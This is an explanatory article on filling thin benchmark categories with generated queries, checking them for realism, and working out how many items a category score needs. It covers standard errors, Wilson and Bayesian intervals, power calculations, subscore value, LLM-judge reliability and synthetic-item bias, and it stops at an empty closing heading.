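# Filling rare benchmark categories with synthetic queries and filtering them for realism

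## Why some benchmark categories have too few items

A benchmark for a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) is a fixed set of test questions and a method for scoring the answers. An item is one question plus whatever the scorer needs to mark the answer. Most large benchmarks sort their items into categories, such as "algebra" or "needs two tools at once", and report a score for each category as well as an overall score. A category score is usually the percentage of that category's items the model got right. Developers use these scores to find a model's weaknesses, and customers use them to choose a model for a particular job.

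A benchmark needs enough items in each category to measure performance there, and often it doesn't have them. Builders who want a test to resemble real use start from queries that people sent to an assistant. Some kinds of request are much rarer than others, so a random sample leaves their categories nearly empty. Many builders fill these categories with synthetic queries, which are written by a language model or produced by a program from a template. They then filter out queries that are broken, repetitive or unlike anything a person would send. How much the resulting score can be trusted depends on the queries generated and which of them the filter keeps.

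### Ten queries out of two thousand

Suppose a company builds a benchmark for its assistant by drawing 2,000 queries at random from its logs. If 0.5% of all user queries are for calendar planning across time zones, such as finding an hour that suits colleagues in Lisbon, Osaka and Denver, the expected number in the sample is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10. The actual count varies by chance, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

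With 10 items in a category, each is worth ten percentage points, so a model that improves from 70% to 80% on calendar planning has answered one more query correctly. To expect 100 calendar items, the company would have to draw 20,000 queries, and it wouldn't need most of the other 19,900. (100 is only a round target here; how many items a category needs is a statistical question.) The problem is much worse for rarer categories. If a category makes up 0.05% of use, a sample of 2,000 queries would contain one such item on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

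### Thin categories in published benchmarks

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can choose the right software function for a request and pass it the right values. Its prompts come partly from experts and partly from users, according to the benchmark's paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The user-contributed categories are labeled "live" and vary widely in size. *BFCL-v4*, part of the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope, lists 1,053 live items in which the model must choose among several functions, 884 in which no available function fits and the model should call none, and 258 simple ones. It lists only 24 items that combine choosing with making several calls at once; 16 "relevance" items, in which a suitable function is available and the model should call it; and 16 "parallel" items, in which one request needs two or more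 independent calls, such as checking the weather in Paris and in Oslo.

The expert-curated part of BFCL has 200 parallel items, so the skill itself isn't hard to test. Users presumably don't often bundle several requests into one query.

Scores are unstable in a category with only 16 items. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports BFCL results for several versions of a theorem-proving model, each with a different amount of further training. In the live parallel category, three of them score 68.75%, 62.5% and 75%, which correspond to 11, 10 and 12 correct answers. The apparent dip and recovery is a change of one answer and then two. Two items are worth 12.5 percentage points in this category, compared with 0.19 in the category of 1,053 items.

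Averaging can carry noise from a small category into the group score. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, score the live group as the unweighted average of its four categories of function calls. One more correct parallel item therefore raises the group score by about 1.6 points, while one more correct item in the largest category raises it by about 0.02.

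Like BFCL, *RealClawBench* (2026) has some very small categories. Its items come from real sessions between developers and a coding agent, with 9 for building a web-app prototype and 9 for updating a specification or other document.

Other benchmarks have thin categories because experts write or check the items, and experts are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small tests, describes FrontierMath as about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than 3 problems. It also reports that LiveBench, a frequently updated general benchmark, averages 55 examples per task. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams to cover several branches of mathematics.

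Bowyer and colleagues point out that items from different sub-tasks do not behave like draws from a single pool, so the size of the whole benchmark does not justify confidence in a small part of it.

### What else a builder could do

Generating items is one of five options, and the other four all have something going for them.

Only collecting more logs gives real queries, but the right ones are hard to find. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for real messages that lead chatbots into unhealthy social behaviour, such as flattery or pretending to be human. From 1.4 million English opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they got 322 usable queries, roughly one in 4,500. They found none for one of their ten behaviours, in which the chatbot proposes a new communication channel unprompted. Having a top model screen every message would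 have cost too much even for a single behaviour, so a weak model screened them all first and stronger models checked only those it kept, which meant that any good query the weak model missed was lost. Huang and colleagues then added 647 rewritten queries, which make up two thirds of the finished benchmark.

The calendar case is easier because 20,000 queries is not many, but a person or model still has to go through all of them to find the 100. The logs also have to exist. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a study of a university chatbot, had only 165 real questions it could evaluate, because they came from students who chose to respond. It also had 1,851 generated questions, which cost almost nothing to produce.

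Benchmark builders can pay experts to write the missing items carefully, but this can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of around $2 million for CUAD, a dataset of 510 labelled contracts, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Calendar queries would cost far less. Paid writers are also not users, so the queries they write may well be unrealistic. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares queries that visitors typed into a live shopping site with queries that people wrote for the researchers, mostly from cards describing an imaginary shopper. The commissioned queries averaged 14.3 words, compared with 4.8 for the real ones. Only 0.4% of the commissioned queries had one or two words, compared with 47.3% of the real ones.

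Merging small categories into larger ones fixes the low item counts without requiring new items. Evidence also suggests that BFCL has more categories than it needs. *BenchScope* (2026) groups BFCL's 20 categories by how closely models' scores on them correlate, which produces seven groups. One group consists of six categories that involve selecting and combining several function calls.

But scores that usually move together can diverge when the difference matters. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on BFCL with two ways of calling functions: the standard structured format and a short program that the model writes itself. Writing a program lowered scores by an average of 14.1 points in the two parallel categories and raised them by 10.0 in the live category where models choose among functions. In a merged score, much of the loss and gain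 would have cancelled out. Part of the loss came from three models that garbled line breaks in longer programs. That kind of fault seems to me too small to show up in an overall score, but it can show up in a category score. The calendar example has the same problem. If its 10 items are merged into a "scheduling" category of 300, a model that fails every time-zone question loses about three points.

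A builder can also decline to give a score. Patel and colleagues come close to this in their side experiments, which had between 31 and 52 items per condition. They print the results with wide error bars, treat any single model's number as "directional rather than conclusive", and draw conclusions only from patterns across models. For 10 calendar items, giving no score is the honest default and takes no extra work, but it leaves the builder without a measure of how well models handle calendar requests. Rare requests can matter a good deal to the people who make them, and an assistant that books a client call for three in the morning does damage even if users seldom ask it to schedule anything.

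A language model can also write 90 calendar queries in a few minutes, which shifts the effort to checking them. In *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, a practical guide for people who test AI products, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend synthetic data before a product has enough traffic and for a known failure that seldom turns up in real data. They also warn that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is in production, so the 0.5% in the calendar example had to come from the logs. Filling the category also raises it to nearly 5% of the benchmark, about ten times its share of real use, so it has to be weighted back down in any overall score meant to reflect real use.

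### The usual procedure

With the calendar category as the example, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Define the categories, tightly enough that two people would sort the same query the same way.
2. Count the real items in each. Calendar planning has 10.
3. Set a minimum. At 100, calendar planning is 90 short.
4. Generate more candidates than the gap requires, since many will fail.
5. Filter out broken queries, unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, which differ in wording but test almost the same thing.
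6. Label the survivors with a correct answer or a marking rule.
7. Check the generated items against the real ones.

Builders vary the order of the steps, and some write the answer before the query. Most of the skill is in step 4, which is harder than it looks. Husain and Shankar caution that simply asking a model for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones, so they have people first specify the variation they want. In step 7, the builder has only 10 real calendar queries to compare against, and skill can't fix that shortage, which is also what made generation necessary.

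### Four ways for generated queries to go wrong

People often use "bad" or "unrealistic" to describe different faults in generated queries, and a filter that catches one fault can miss another.

An item is valid if it is answerable, has the right answer attached, and tests its category. For example, a person might well send the query "Book a call for 3 pm London time on 20 March and tell me when it starts in New York." The call starts at 11 am in New York, because American clocks go forward earlier in March than British ones and the time difference on that date is four hours. If the generator assumed the usual five hours, the attached answer would be 10 am, and the benchmark would mark a correct model wrong.

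Realism concerns whether a single query looks like something a real user would send. "As a marketing professional coordinating with international stakeholders, I would appreciate your help in identifying a mutually convenient 45-minute window for participants in Berlin, Singapore and São Paulo" is answerable, given the calendars, and tests time zones, but hardly anyone types like that. Generated queries can often be recognized by their length alone. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, generated queries for the shopping site averaged 17.6 words, even longer than the commissioned ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied a commercial question-answering system and found that one generated set, full of instructions and chatty openings, averaged 21.5 words per query. Real queries averaged 7.0 words, and only 21% of them were well-formed sentences.

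A query can be valid and sound natural but still be too easy or too hard. A real user could easily ask "whats 2pm paris time in berlin", and almost every model will correctly answer 2 pm because the two cities share a time zone. If a category were full of such items, most models would score high, and the scores would barely distinguish those that can convert between Osaka and Denver time from those that can't. A category can also be too hard if the generator tends to produce puzzles with nine participants on five continents.

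A set of queries is representative if it has the same mix of topics, wording and difficulty as real use. "9am new york in london time?" is a good item on its own. But if 80 of the 90 generated queries are conversions like it, while real users mostly want to move existing meetings, the category measures the wrong thing, and a filter that checks queries one at a time will pass every item. Similarly, in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of what students asked a university chatbot, but none of the 1,851 generated questions were about it.

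## Statistical theory: how many items a category score needs

A category score is an estimate. The company with 10 calendar queries wants to know how often a model would succeed across all the calendar queries its users might send, and the 10 are only a sample of those. The accuracy over the whole population is p, and the score on the sample is p̂. The two rarely match exactly, and the likely size of the gap depends mostly on the number of items in the sample, n.

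### The standard error of a score

Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with true accuracy p gets a 1 with probability p, so the average mark is p. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from p. A right answer lies 1 − p away and a wrong one lies p away, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the items are independent, their variances add, and the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, or typical size of the miss, is the square root:

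SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the category score is 12.6 points with 10 items and 4 points with 100. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The usual way to turn this into error bars relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the builder puts p̂ in place of the unknown p and reports p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, the normal 95% confidence interval. The "95%" means that if the company repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain p. The share that actually do is the interval's coverage.

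*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for tests of language models, and it works well for large benchmarks. But the paper's worked examples all have at least 164 questions, and many categories have far fewer.

### Why the normal interval fails in small categories

Suppose a model gets all 10 calendar queries right. Then p̂ is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. But a model that fails one calendar query in five would still get all 10 right about 11% of the time.

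With 8 of 10 correct, the normal interval runs from 55% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues computed normal intervals for real models on a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some of the intervals had zero width, and others extended outside the 0–100% range.

The interval's width, like its centre, depends on p̂. When chance raises an already high score, the estimated error shrinks, so the interval is narrowest where the score may overstate performance the most.

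The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate value of p would imply. It keeps every p that lies within z standard errors of the observed score, where z is 1.96 for 95%. Solving for the two end points gives

(p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

The first part moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, by a lot when n is small and hardly at all when n is large. The z²/4n² term under the square root keeps the width above zero even when the score is perfect.

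A Bayesian interval reaches nearly the same place by another route. The Beta-Bernoulli version starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the updated belief about p is a Beta distribution,

p ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1),

and the 95% interval is what remains after cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end. Any statistics package will do it in a line or two.

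| Result | Normal | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 48% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

A score of 8 out of 10 could come from a model that fails half of all calendar queries or from one that hardly ever fails. At 80 out of 100, the range is 16 percentage points wide, and the choice of formula barely affects it.

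Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers, also fell short. For example, resampling ten right answers can only produce more right answers. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% throughout. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than it needs to be.

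Coverage for smaller sizes can be calculated exactly for the same set-up. If all values of true accuracy are equally likely, then all numbers of right answers from 0 to n are equally likely too. With 10 items, 2 of the 11 possible results are all right or all wrong, and both give a zero-width interval that misses the true accuracy. Misses from the other nine results bring coverage down to about 77%. With 3 items, coverage is about 50%.

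This simulation favors the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies clustered around 83%, which is closer to how good models perform on an easy category. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank as items were added. An interval that is too wide is a safer error than one that is too narrow. For a single category score, there is no good reason to prefer the normal interval.

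### Items for a given margin

A builder can run the calculation backwards. For a margin of m either side of the score,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

| Margin | Items if true accuracy is 50% | Items if true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | about 96 | about 61 |
| ±5 points | about 385 | about 246 |
| ±3 points | about 1,067 | about 683 |

The 50% column is the safe one for planning, since the builder doesn't yet know how models will score and p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. By the same formula, 10 items give a margin of 31 points.

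When new items are hard to find, asking the model each existing question several times makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. Language models often vary their answers to the same question, so part of the error in a score comes from this inconsistency and part from which questions happened to land in the sample. Repeating the questions reduces only the error from inconsistency. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, and two thirds of the variance comes from inconsistency. On those assumptions, asking 10 calendar queries once each gives a standard error of 15.8 points. Asking each one ten times and averaging lowers it to 10.0, and no number of repeats gets it below 9.1. Asking 100 different queries once each would give 5.0.

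The builder has to average the repeats for each question before computing the error. Treating 100 answers to 10 questions as 100 items would make the error bars far too narrow. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to make answers repeatable, because this can shift the score and increase the differences between questions.

### Failures that never appear

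For some categories the average score matters less than a particular failure, such as booking a client call for three in the morning. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper confidence limit on f is found by setting this chance to 0.05. The solution is f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

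If a model passes all 30 items in a category, its failure rate could still be near 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). Passing 100 items lowers that limit to 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the model fails one of the 300, the builder needs roughly 475 items in total, with no other failure, to support the same 1% limit. With 10 calendar queries the exact limit is 26%, so a model that mishandles a quarter of all meetings could still pass all 10.

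### Comparing two models

Most people use category scores to choose between models, and the difference between two scores has more error than either score alone. Suppose one model's true accuracy on calendar planning is 80% and another's is 70%. If they match those rates exactly on a sample of 10 items, getting 8 and 7 right, the Beta-Bernoulli method gives only a 68% chance that the first model is better. If they get 80 and 70 right out of 100, the chance is about 95%.

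Those figures describe what a builder can say once the results are in. Planning a test needs a further quantity, its power, which is the chance that the test will detect a difference that really exists. The usual target is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of items is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference on one item. If each model answers its own separate set of questions, the two variances add: V = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37. With δ = 0.1, that comes to about 290 items per model.

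The test needs fewer items when both models answer the same questions, because an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. Only items that exactly one model gets right can separate them. If D is the share of such items, V becomes D − δ². Two models that disagree on a fifth of the items have V = 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the test needs about 150 shared items. In the extreme case where the better model gets right every item the weaker one does, plus another tenth of the items, D is 10% and about 70 items are enough. If the models' successes are unrelated, D is 38% and the test again needs about 290.

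Detecting smaller differences takes many more items. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions that both models answer, assuming that scores vary continuously between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5 between models. Miller also suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. A rare category could reach that size only if nearly all of its questions were generated.

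A very small category can have too few items for a paired test to find a significant difference between two models. McNemar's test, one of the paired tests in the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements that all favour the same model have a two-sided probability of 6.25%, above the customary 5% threshold, and six have 3.1%. For a significant difference in a category of 10 items, one model must therefore win at least six items and lose none, or win at least eight and lose one. The theorem-proving models that scored 10, 11 and 12 out of 16 on BFCL's live parallel category differ by at most two items, so their differences could not have been close to significant, whichever items each model got right.

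Items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong do not help compare those models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. All 29 models missed the same 85 questions. Those questions may separate later models, but the test had 428 useful items for comparing these 29.

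### The best and worst of twenty categories

A builder who has 20 category scores will look first at the highest and the lowest. Suppose each category has 20 items and a model's true accuracy is 70% in every category. The standard error of each score is about 10 points, but under the binomial distribution the expected best score is 88% and the expected worst is 50%. A builder who reported these scores as a strength and a weakness would be describing a 38-point gap that is due entirely to chance.

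With 100 items per category the expected gap is still about 17 points. It takes about 290 to bring it down to 10.

Significance tests have the same problem. If a builder compares two equally good models in 20 separate categories, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A correction makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Under Holm's method, which Chandrahas implements, the smallest of the 20 p-values has to fall below 0.05/20 = 0.25% for any result to count as significant. With McNemar's test, that requires the models to disagree on at least ten items, even if every disagreement favors the same model. In a 20-item category, one model would have to beat the other on at least half the items, and on well over half if it lost any.

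Even with a large sample, small differences between models may not be statistically significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, far more than most categories have. After Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired test on the actual answers might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

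A correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison made. Someone who scans 20 categories and tests only the most striking gap has still made 20 comparisons.

### Borrowing strength from other categories

If a model scores 70% overall but gets only 4 out of 10 calendar planning items right, its true accuracy on calendar planning is probably higher than 40%. The lowest category score is usually low partly by chance, and the scores in other categories are evidence of the model's general ability. Partial pooling uses that evidence by moving each category score part of the way towards the overall average, with the scores of small categories moving furthest.

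Bowyer and colleagues give a model of this kind for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The same structure suits categories. Let the true category accuracies vary around an overall accuracy θ according to a Beta distribution, and let d measure how tightly they bunch together. For known θ and d, the best estimate for a category with k right answers out of n is

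(dθ + k)/(d + n).

Using d has the same effect as adding d imaginary items to the category, which the model answers at its average rate θ. If θ is 70% and true category accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, d is 20. A score of 4 out of 10 then becomes (14 + 4)/30 = 60%. A score of 40 out of 100 becomes 45%, because the 100 real items outweigh the 20 imaginary ones. In practice, the builder estimates θ and d from all the categories together.

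Across many categories, pooled estimates usually have smaller errors than raw ones, but they are less reliable for unusual categories. If the model's true accuracy on calendar queries is only 40%, the pooled estimate from 10 items will usually be too high, because the method assumes that calendar planning resembles the other categories. Builders often want separate scores in order to find such exceptions. Pooling helps people avoid chasing false weaknesses but makes a surprising one harder to confirm, so it makes sense to report the raw count beside the pooled estimate. A large, unexpected gap between them is a reason to get more calendar items.

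### When a category score adds anything to the total

Examination boards faced the same problem long before language models existed. Candidates and teachers ask for separate marks in areas such as algebra or reading, which psychologists call subscores, and the boards have to decide whether those marks are worth reporting. Most AI benchmarks report subscores. The coding records of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, list scores for subsets of the task in 363 entries and none in 91.

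Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed comparing the subscore and the total score by their squared error as estimates of a candidate's true skill in the subscore's area. If the total score predicts true algebra skill better than the algebra score does, the algebra score is mostly noise and the exam board shouldn't report it.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011), a teaching guide for exam designers, explains how to calculate whether a subscore adds value over the total score. The baseline is the error from guessing that every candidate has average algebra skill. Estimating each candidate's skill from either the algebra subscore or the total score reduces that error by some proportion. For the subscore, the proportion equals its reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the same section. For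 the total, it depends on both reliability and how closely the sections correlate. The subscore adds value only when its proportion is larger.

Their example is a test for primary school teachers with four sections of 30 questions each:

| Section | Error reduction from the subscore | Error reduction from the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
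| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only mathematics passes. For science, a candidate's total is a better guide to true science knowledge than 30 science questions are.

This result is common. *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) applied the method to existing exams and to simulated data, and 16 of the 25 exams had no subscore with added value. The simulations suggested that a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error. Twenty items is far fewer than 385, but it is the number needed for the category score to be a better guide than the total score to performance in that category, provided the category is nearly as distinct from the others as reading is from mathematics. The category score may still be imprecise.

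Sinharay and colleagues also tested 10-item scores by splitting the teachers' test into three roughly equivalent short forms, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science questions. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored in the bottom quarter in science, but 34% and 49% of them scored above the bottom quarter on the other two forms. On the first form, 384 candidates seemed strong in mathematics and weak in science because they answered 8 mathematics questions correctly but only 4 science questions. Only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on each of the other forms. If a school had sent all 384 to extra science lessons, it would have selected many of them because of chance variation in their scores.

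For a quick check at the planning stage, Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, fitted a formula to simulated exams:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test.

The correlation is again corrected for measurement error, and a subscore is worth reporting if the equation gives a value above 1. A section with a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82 gets 0.90, so its subscore is not worth reporting. On two real medical and public health exams, the equation led to the same decision as the full method for all 12 subscores.

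A weighted average of the subscore and the total, which is a form of partial pooling, did better than either alone in every section of the teachers' test. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical candidate who gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics but has a nearly average total. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on her mathematics mark alone, 18.3 based on her total alone, and 14.4 based on the weighted average.

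This theory is harder to apply to language models, partly because there are so few of them. An exam has thousands of candidates, but Sharma and colleagues had only 29 models to test whether the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam measure different abilities. They looked for groups of questions on which the same models tend to succeed. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation in the answers. In simulations where the models had only one general ability, the labels explained an average of 3.1% through sampling noise alone, and the result would have had to reach 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities. Sharma and colleagues did not interpret ability estimates for engineering, chemistry and physics, which had 18, 22 and 26 questions, because a statistical model fitted to so few items is unreliable.

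In one of their four tests, however, models' rankings varied from subject to subject more than a single ability would predict. The typical correlation between two subjects was 0.43, and only 0.6% of the simulations produced one that low. In the simulations, the study could usually detect separate abilities if they were correlated at 0.8 or less, but not at 0.9. So the subjects probably don't test eight clearly separate skills, but there may be smaller differences between them.

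A subscore can also fail the exam boards' test and still be useful to a developer, because the test measures whether a category separates one candidate from another. If every model scores 80% overall and 30% on calendar planning, the category doesn't separate the models, but every developer would want to know about the low score. Correlations across existing models also don't show what happens after a change, as Patel and colleagues' comparison of two ways to call functions demonstrated. Low added value is a good argument against ranking models by category, but a weaker one against measuring the category at all.

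### When another language model marks the answers

The analysis so far assumes that the marks are correct. That is reasonable when the answer is "11 am", but not for a request such as "write a polite note moving the Osaka call". Many builders score open-ended items with an LLM judge, a language model that rates the answers. Judges differ in how they rate, so one may give higher marks to model A's long answers while another gives higher marks to model B's brisk ones.

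Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study from September 2026, shows that this kind of disagreement puts a ceiling on reliability. Anand collected about 350,000 ratings of 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) from nine judges on a scale from 0 to 5. The analysis divides the variation in ratings into components. Write S for the real differences between systems, I for the way systems do better or worse on particular items, J for the way particular judges favour particular systems, and R for what is left over. If each judge rates each answer once, the error in comparing systems is

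I/items + J/judges + R/(items × judges),

and reliability is S/(S + error). More items shrink I and R. They do nothing to J. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability climbs to S/(S + J) and stops there. The algebra is standard in educational testing; Anand's contribution was to measure how high the ceiling is for benchmarks that people use.

The ceiling depends a good deal on the judges. With six current models as judges, the single-judge ceiling was 0.798 for questions from MT-Bench, 0.829 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.918 for Arena-Hard, three well-known tests of open-ended answers. The usual standard is 0.8, so one judge could not reach it on MT-Bench's questions with any number of items, but five judges could with 30. Adding three judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, lowered the MT-Bench ceiling to 0.600. With that larger panel, the smallest difference between two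 systems that one judge could detect was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80.

Changing how the judge works can raise the ceiling more cheaply than hiring extra judges. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and, for some questions, reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed at 30 items fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a rating raised the ceiling to 0.986. That estimate rests on only 11 systems and has a wide range of uncertainty, but even the bottom of the range, 0.934, was well above the ceilings under the rubric. In these comparisons, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

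This changes how someone filling a rare category should spend their budget. For MT-Bench questions graded with the generic rubric, Anand found that the best plan was 30 items and 4 judges with a budget of 120 ratings per system, and 108 items and 10 judges with 1,080 ratings. A builder who generates 500 calendar items and has one model grade them with a rubric may gain less from the last 400 items than from a second judge.

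### The minimum depends on the decision

The number of items a category score needs depends on what people use the score to decide. Ten can be enough to tell a broken feature from a working one. A model that gets 30% of calendar queries right will score 5 or lower out of 10 about 95% of the time, while a model that gets 80% right will do so about 3% of the time. For this decision, the company needs only the real queries it already has.

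The sizes below assume correct marks and independent items; sets of closely related items have to be larger.

| Decision | Items in the category |
|---|---|
| Tell a model that gets 30% right from one that gets 80% right | 10 |
| Show that a failure occurs less than 10% of the time | 30, with no failures |
| Report a score to within 10 points | about 96 |
| Choose between models at 80% and 70%, using the same items | about 150, if they disagree on a fifth |
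| Choose between the same models, using separate items | about 290 each |
| Keep the chance gap between best and worst of 20 equal categories to 10 points | about 290 each |
| Show that a failure occurs less than 1% of the time | 300, with no failures |
| Report a score to within 3 points | about 1,067 |

The target of 100 calendar items is enough for a company that wants to publish a rough score, but it is too small for choosing between two good assistants unless they agree on most items. If the company is worried about an error such as booking a call for three in the morning, finding no such errors in 100 items would still be consistent with the error affecting 3% of users who ask.

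## Statistical theory: what generated items add and what they distort

The usual formulas for standard errors and sample sizes treat the items in a category as a random sample of what users ask. The 10 calendar queries from the company's logs are such a sample. Generated queries are a sample of what a language model writes, and the model being tested may be more or less accurate on them than on real queries. With enough generated queries, the company can measure a model's accuracy on them very precisely, but it wants to know the accuracy on its users' queries.

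### Variance and bias

Let p be the model's accuracy on users' calendar queries and q its accuracy on the generator's. A score p̂ from n synthetic items misses p by

p̂ − p = (p̂ − q) + (q − p).

The difference p̂ − q depends on which synthetic queries happened to turn up, and over many batches it averages zero. The difference q − p is the bias, and it stays the same however many queries the generator writes. If we square the miss and average over batches, the cross term disappears:

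expected squared error = q(1 − q)/n + (q − p)².

Adding items shrinks the variance, q(1 − q)/n, but not the squared bias. The square root of their sum is a typical error in points, which can be compared directly with a standard error.

Suppose the model's true accuracy p is 80% on real queries, and the synthetic queries are slightly too easy, so its accuracy q on them is 88%. A score from the 10 real items is unbiased but has a typical error of 12.6 points. With 200 synthetic items, chance contributes only 2.3 points of error, but the 8-point bias raises the total to √(2.3² + 8²) = 8.3. The synthetic score is therefore usually closer to the true accuracy, but its error bars are badly wrong. If the model gets 176 of the 200 right, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 92% and excludes the true 80%. Over repeated batches of 200, about five intervals in six would exclude it.

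An estimate from 23 real items has the same typical error as one from the 200 synthetic items, and more real items reduce the error further. The table repeats the calculation for other biases, assuming a true accuracy of 80% and synthetic items that are too easy.

| Bias | Typical error of 200 synthetic items | Real items with the same error | Real items that match unlimited synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
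| 0 points | 2.8 points | 200 | no limit |
| 2 points | 3.4 points | 141 | 400 |
| 4 points | 4.8 points | 70 | 100 |
| 8 points | 8.3 points | 23 | 25 |
| 15 points | 15.1 points | 7 | 7 |

With a bias of 8 points, going from 200 synthetic items to a million raises their worth from 23 real items to 25. With a bias of 15 points, the 200 are a worse guide than the 10 queries the company started with, and their interval would run from about 91% to 97%. (These biases are invented; experiments that give the same models generated and human-written items can measure real ones.)

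Mixing real and synthetic queries reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the company scores its 10 real queries together with 90 synthetic ones that are 8 points too easy, the bias is 7.2 points and the typical error is 7.9 points, about twice what 100 real queries would give.

The company could subtract the bias if it knew how large it was, but it has to estimate the bias from the gap between the real and synthetic scores. With 10 real queries, that gap has a standard error of about 13 points. An 80% chance of detecting an 8-point bias takes about 196 real queries, even with unlimited synthetic ones, and a company with that many real calendar queries would have little need for a generator.

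Bias does less harm when the company only wants to know which of two models is better, because some of it cancels out. Easy items still narrow the gap between the two scores, though. If they remove 40% of each model's failures, scores of 80% and 70% become 88% and 82%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. When each model is tested on different items, detecting a 6-point gap takes about 550 items per model, compared with 290 for the original gap. The bias can also differ between models, for instance if one of them wrote the test, and then even the ranking can be wrong.

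### How an imperfect generator can still help

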